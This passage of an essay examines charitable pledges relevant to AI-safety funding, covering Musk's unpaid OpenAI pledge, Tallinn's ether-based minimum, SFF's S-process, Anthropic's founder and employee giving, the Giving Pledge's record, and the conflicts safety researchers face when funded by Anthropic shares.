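In an email to Brockman that OpenAI published in 2024, Musk had proposed announcing $1 billion because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wrote, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

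OpenAI received $133.2 million from 2016 to 2020, which was 13% of the announced sum. That figure overstates how much of the pledge the funders paid, because it includes $30 million from Open Philanthropy, which had not joined the pledge. Without that grant, the total is about $103 million, of which Musk gave about $38 million.

OpenAI would have had trouble collecting the rest. The announcement did not state how much each funder had promised or when the money was due. Musk's email was more specific, and OpenAI could have argued that it relied on his offer when it hired researchers. But he sent the email to a co-founder before OpenAI was incorporated, and an offer to cover a shortfall is hard to enforce when nobody has said how much the other funders owe. OpenAI does not appear to have sued any funder. In 2017 it was still trying to keep Musk's support, and a charity that sues one donor may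 deter others.

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion, the same sum that OpenAI's donors had announced and mostly not paid. The missing donations don't fully explain OpenAI's commercial turn, because by 2017 the founders doubted that donations could ever pay for AGI. But the donors' figure was chosen largely to impress people, and a researcher might have joined in 2016 because of it.

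### Tallinn's minimum

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder whose money helped Lightcone settle with FTX's estate, made a more modest promise that outsiders could check. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* made "a concrete commitment for 2020-2024." Each year, he would give at least the value of 20,000 ether, the Ethereum network's currency, at that year's lowest price. He published the results each spring.

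For 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, so the minimum was 20,000 × $2,100, or $42 million. Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, reported $51 million in "endpoint grants." He listed another $2 million for administration and software separately, so he would have met the minimum without it. The table compares that year with 2021, using the figures in Tallinn's *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*:

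| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price of ether | $718.11 | $2,100 |
| Minimum for the year | $14.4 million | $42 million |
| Grants made | $22 million | $51 million |
| Amount above the minimum | 53% | 21% |

Using the lowest price made the promise easier to keep. Tallinn's 2024 grants would have met the pledge at any price up to $2,550, but at $3,000 he would have been $9 million short. The formula also protected him from having to sell after prices fell to meet a target set when they were high. It was less convenient for charities, because nobody could know the minimum donation until the year was over, and a crash would have reduced it just when other cryptocurrency donors were also poorer.

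Charities probably could not have sued Tallinn for missing the target, since he had not promised any of them a particular sum. The pledge worked because he gave a number, a formula and a date, so anyone could have noticed if he failed. The numbers come from his own reports, and he set a minimum low enough to beat comfortably.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which Tallinn does much of his giving, runs grant rounds using a method called the S-process. Several recommenders read the applications, and each estimates how valuable the first dollars to a group would be and how quickly the value falls as the group gets more. A computer program then simulates the recommenders taking turns to give money where each thinks it would do the most good. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates, and the funders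 make the final decisions.

Suppose two recommenders have $300,000 to divide between the invented institute and a university project, in steps of $100,000. The first recommender gives 10 points to the institute's first $100,000, 6 to its second, and 5 to the project's first. The second recommender gives 9 points to the project's first $100,000 and 4 to the institute's first.

1. The first recommender gives $100,000 to the institute.
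2. The second gives $100,000 to the project.
3. The first gives another $100,000 to the institute, because 6 points is more than the project now offers.

The institute receives $200,000 although one of the two recommenders was unenthusiastic. A committee that required consensus might have given it nothing. The method therefore suits unusual research that one expert believes in, though it will also fund some projects that the expert is wrong about.

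Tallinn's five-year pledge ran through the end of 2024. He has kept giving since, and promised at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round. But he wrote that SFF's funds were getting "ridiculously contested" and that he wanted applicants to raise money more widely, and many of them are now looking to Anthropic for funding.

### What Anthropic's founders promised

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. According to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua 2026), they together hold roughly 1.69 billion shares and have each pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes. The pledges cover about 1.35 billion shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price.

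The company's securities filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). That wording would make it hard for a charity to argue that it had reasonably relied on the money. Section 90(2) would probably not help either, because the founders have expressly kept the right to change their minds. They have not decided on amounts, timing or recipients, and could give through charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds.

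The founders also may have to wait up to 365 days after November 18, 2026, to sell most of their shares, though they could sell some after about 180 days. A lack of large gifts in the first half of 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that their pledges were insincere.

Anthropic's founders can give away most of their shares without losing their voting power, so one common reason for delay won't apply to them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives a company owned by the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A founder remains a member of that company by keeping 2% of the ordinary shares he or she held at the offering, and so could give away the other 98%. A separate trust elects most of Anthropic's directors.

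Some of the giving will be easy to check. Under American securities law, directors and top executives of listed companies must report gifts of their own shares within two business days. Dario and Daniela Amodei both sit on Anthropic's board, so the public will learn quickly if either gives away a large block of shares. The reports won't show how much of the money then reaches working charities.

### Staff shares and the company's match

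About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its equity donation program. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff, according to Canelakes, who relied on plan documents filed with the offering. This suggests that Anthropic reduced the match for later hires but kept the old ratio for earlier ones.

TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring roughly $53 billion in matching shares. If those estimates are right and the two ratios are the only ones, about $15 billion of the staff's shares qualify for the higher match and $8 billion for the lower.

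The match is much more likely to be enforceable than the founders' pledge. An employee who gives up shares because the company has promised in writing to add three times as many can argue both that there was an exchange and that they relied on the promise. Anthropic could limit this by reserving a right in the plan to change or cancel matches, but it evidently regards the program as a real cost. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company showed prospective investors a noncash expense that gave some indication of the large sums nonprofits were about to receive.

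Staff gifts become irrevocable when a charity takes ownership of the shares. Until then an employee has only pledged them, and the published $23 billion figure does not separate pledged shares from transferred ones. Charities already own some shares. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the filing's exhibits include two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, vote shares owned by charities.

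This table puts the main sums at $87.64 a share, the closing price on November 23:

| Source | Approximate value | Can the donor still back out? |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% pledge | $118 billion | Yes |
| Staff's pledged shares | $21 billion | Not once a charity owns the shares |
| Company's matching shares | $49 billion | Probably not after an employee has given in reliance on the match, unless the plan allows it |
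| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Largely yes, because Anthropic owns the fund |

### A fund that is not a charity

The Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, whereas the OpenAI Foundation is a charity that controls a company. Moving shares into the fund does not by itself give anything away.

Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). It said it chose this structure over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between forms of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. It also promised not to use the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political gifts. The flexibility may well be useful, but an attorney general who supervises charities would have little to protect until the fund gives something to a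 charity. Anthropic has promised more detail on how it will govern the fund but has not announced when it will distribute the money.

Anthropic's board may, but does not have to, add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value. If the baseline is the $83 offering price, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition could come at $124.50 a share and would be worth about $42 billion.

Anthropic has made a smaller but firmer promise. In November 2026 it pledged $50 million through 2027 to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation for Bay Area nonprofits. The first $500,000 has gone to four local organizations. Because Anthropic specified the recipient, the sum and the period, the foundation would at least know what to claim if the company refused to pay the rest.

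### What an irrevocable gift leaves open

Suppose a longer-serving employee gives 10,000 shares to a donor-advised fund, and Anthropic adds 30,000 more to the same account. At $87.64 a share, the account holds about $3.5 million. The employee can't take the money back but has no deadline for recommending grants, and the law doesn't require the account to pay out anything each year. If it paid out 5% a year, it would grant about $175,000 in the first year.

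The amount isn't settled either. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $87.64 two sessions later. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, Associated Press, 2026) reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring. If the fund can't sell until then and the price falls to $60, the account will be worth $2.4 million.

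AI safety groups may also get much less than they hope. Pollard found nonprofits in fields from global health to animal welfare seeking the same donors, and the philosopher Peter Singer called the moment a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity for work on extreme poverty. Dario Amodei has presented the founders' pledge largely as an answer to inequality, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society." Anthropic's example of how the Public Benefit Fund might be used concerns workers who lose their jobs. The company does its safety research in-house because that work also has commercial value.

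But even a small share would change the field. If a tenth of the staff's gifts and matching shares went to AI safety, the field would receive about $7 billion, around four times what the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expected the larger funders to give in 2026. Spread over 20 years, that would be $350 million a year, roughly what Coefficient gave to the field in 2025.

### Do rich people keep their pledges?

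The closest precedent for the founders' promise is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signers promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills, and nobody can sue them if they don't. By July 2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed, according to the Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15*.

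The institute, a progressive think tank, found the pledge mostly unfulfilled. The NonProfit Times' *Nearly All Giving Pledge Dollars Go To Donors’ Private Foundations* reported that 32 of the 57 American signers from 2010 were still billionaires, and that their combined wealth had grown 283% since they signed. Of the 22 signers who had died, only Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune in duty-free shops, had given away everything while he was alive. Fortune (2025) reported that only one living couple from the 2010 group had met the pledge.

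These figures are bad, and they show that fortunes can grow faster than their owners give them away. Someone who had $10 billion in 2010 and whose wealth grew as much as this group's would now have about $38 billion, and would need to give away $19 billion to halve it. But the figures don't show that most signers have broken the pledge, because a living signer can still keep it by leaving the money to charity in a will. The 283% also leaves out anyone who had stopped being a billionaire, including those who did so by giving their money away.

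Much of what the Giving Pledge's signers have given has not reached working charities. Almost 80% of the original signers' gifts went to their own foundations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025). Those foundations must at least follow the 5% payout rule, which does not apply to the donor-advised funds that Anthropic's employees use.

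Signing the Giving Pledge has also not been a reliable sign of good character. Sam Bankman-Fried signed in June 2022, when Forbes put his fortune at $21 billion (Wang, 2022, *Giant crypto exchange founder Sam Bankman-Fried promises to give away most*). Five months later his exchange, FTX, was bankrupt. Sam Altman and his husband signed in May 2024 (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman and Husband Among New Giving Pledge Signers*), and it is far too early to judge them. Peter Thiel, one of OpenAI's announced funders in 2015, said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026) that the pledge had "really run out of energy."

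Anthropic's founders have promised a larger share than the Giving Pledge asks for, and Kaplan recalls discussing with Dario Amodei, when both were doctoral students, which charitable causes could do the most good. That makes it more believable that they intend to keep their promise. But the Giving Pledge's record suggests that they are more likely to give slowly than to be insincere, and their pledge sets no date for giving.

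### Should pledges bind?

Donors can already bind themselves in several ways. The founders could sign an agreement with a named charity, put shares into an irrevocable charitable trust, or give them to a foundation as soon as the rules on selling allow. Founders Pledge, a London-based charity, asks entrepreneurs for a legally binding promise to donate part of what they make when they sell their companies. Legislatures could go further by adopting the rule in section 90(2) or by requiring donor-advised funds to pay out a minimum each year.

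The case for making promises binding is strongest when others act on them. Charities are already preparing to expand with Anthropic's money, researchers may turn down other jobs, and other funders may leave the field because they think it will soon be well funded. A founder who gets credit for a $10 billion pledge today should perhaps bear some of their losses if the money never arrives.

But a binding pledge could lead to worse giving. A founder who had to name recipients in 2026 would choose them before knowing which problems AI will cause or which organizations will be effective. If the founder promised a fixed sum and the shares then lost most of their value, the charity would have a claim against someone who could no longer pay. A binding Giving Pledge would have gained Bankman-Fried's recipients little, because they would have had to wait for payment alongside FTX's creditors.

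Tax law also generally bars a private foundation from paying a debt that its founder personally owes, even a debt to a charity. If Kaplan bound himself to give $1 billion to a university, his foundation could not simply pay it for him. He would have to give the money himself or have the foundation make the promise in its own name.

The bigger risk is that people would promise less. If every public pledge became a debt, lawyers would advise their clients to say nothing until they were ready to pay, and the early promises that encourage other donors would disappear. That is a good reason not to make all pledges enforceable, but a pledge should still have a timetable. As a compromise suggested by Tallinn's example, the founders could each publish a yearly minimum, such as 4% of their pledged shares, and report every spring how much had reached working charities. At the November price, they would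 give about $4.7 billion a year between them and finish in 25 years. They could keep the right to revoke the pledge, but any revocation would be public.

### Living on the shares of a company under study

If the invented institute depended on donor-advised funds full of Anthropic shares, it would face much the same conflict as a recipient of the OpenAI Foundation's money. A damaging finding about a Claude model could lower the value of the funds that pay the institute's researchers and annoy the employees who recommend the grants, some of whom may have trained the model.

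The pressure would be weaker, though, because the money will come from many employees with different opinions instead of one board, so one offended donor couldn't close the institute. Some of those employees presumably joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. Once a fund has sold its Anthropic shares, its grants no longer depend on their price. Donations from a company's employees also tie a recipient to the company less closely than a contract with it would.

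A research group can guard against one donor's displeasure by raising money from many donors. That gives it little protection from a crash in Anthropic's stock if the donors are all Anthropic employees paid in that stock. A serious accident with a Claude model would probably make independent safety research more urgent and, by lowering the stock's value, cut its funding at the same time.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, of $124 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn*, so SFF's largest backer also has a stake in the company. He sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute too, which refuses money from AI companies and whose safety index ranked Anthropic first overall. Nothing suggests that his investment affected the ranking, but readers of the index have reason to want to know about it.

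A rule against taking money from AI companies will cover fewer and fewer of these ties. A donor-advised fund can make grants without naming the person who recommended them, so an institute may not know that an Anthropic employee is paying for its study of Claude. The institute could ask the funds which company's shares the money came from, publish the total for each company, and limit how much of that total it spends on work about the same company. It could also ask donors to sell the shares and pay for several years at once, so that its researchers would keep their funding if the share price fell or the donors changed their minds.
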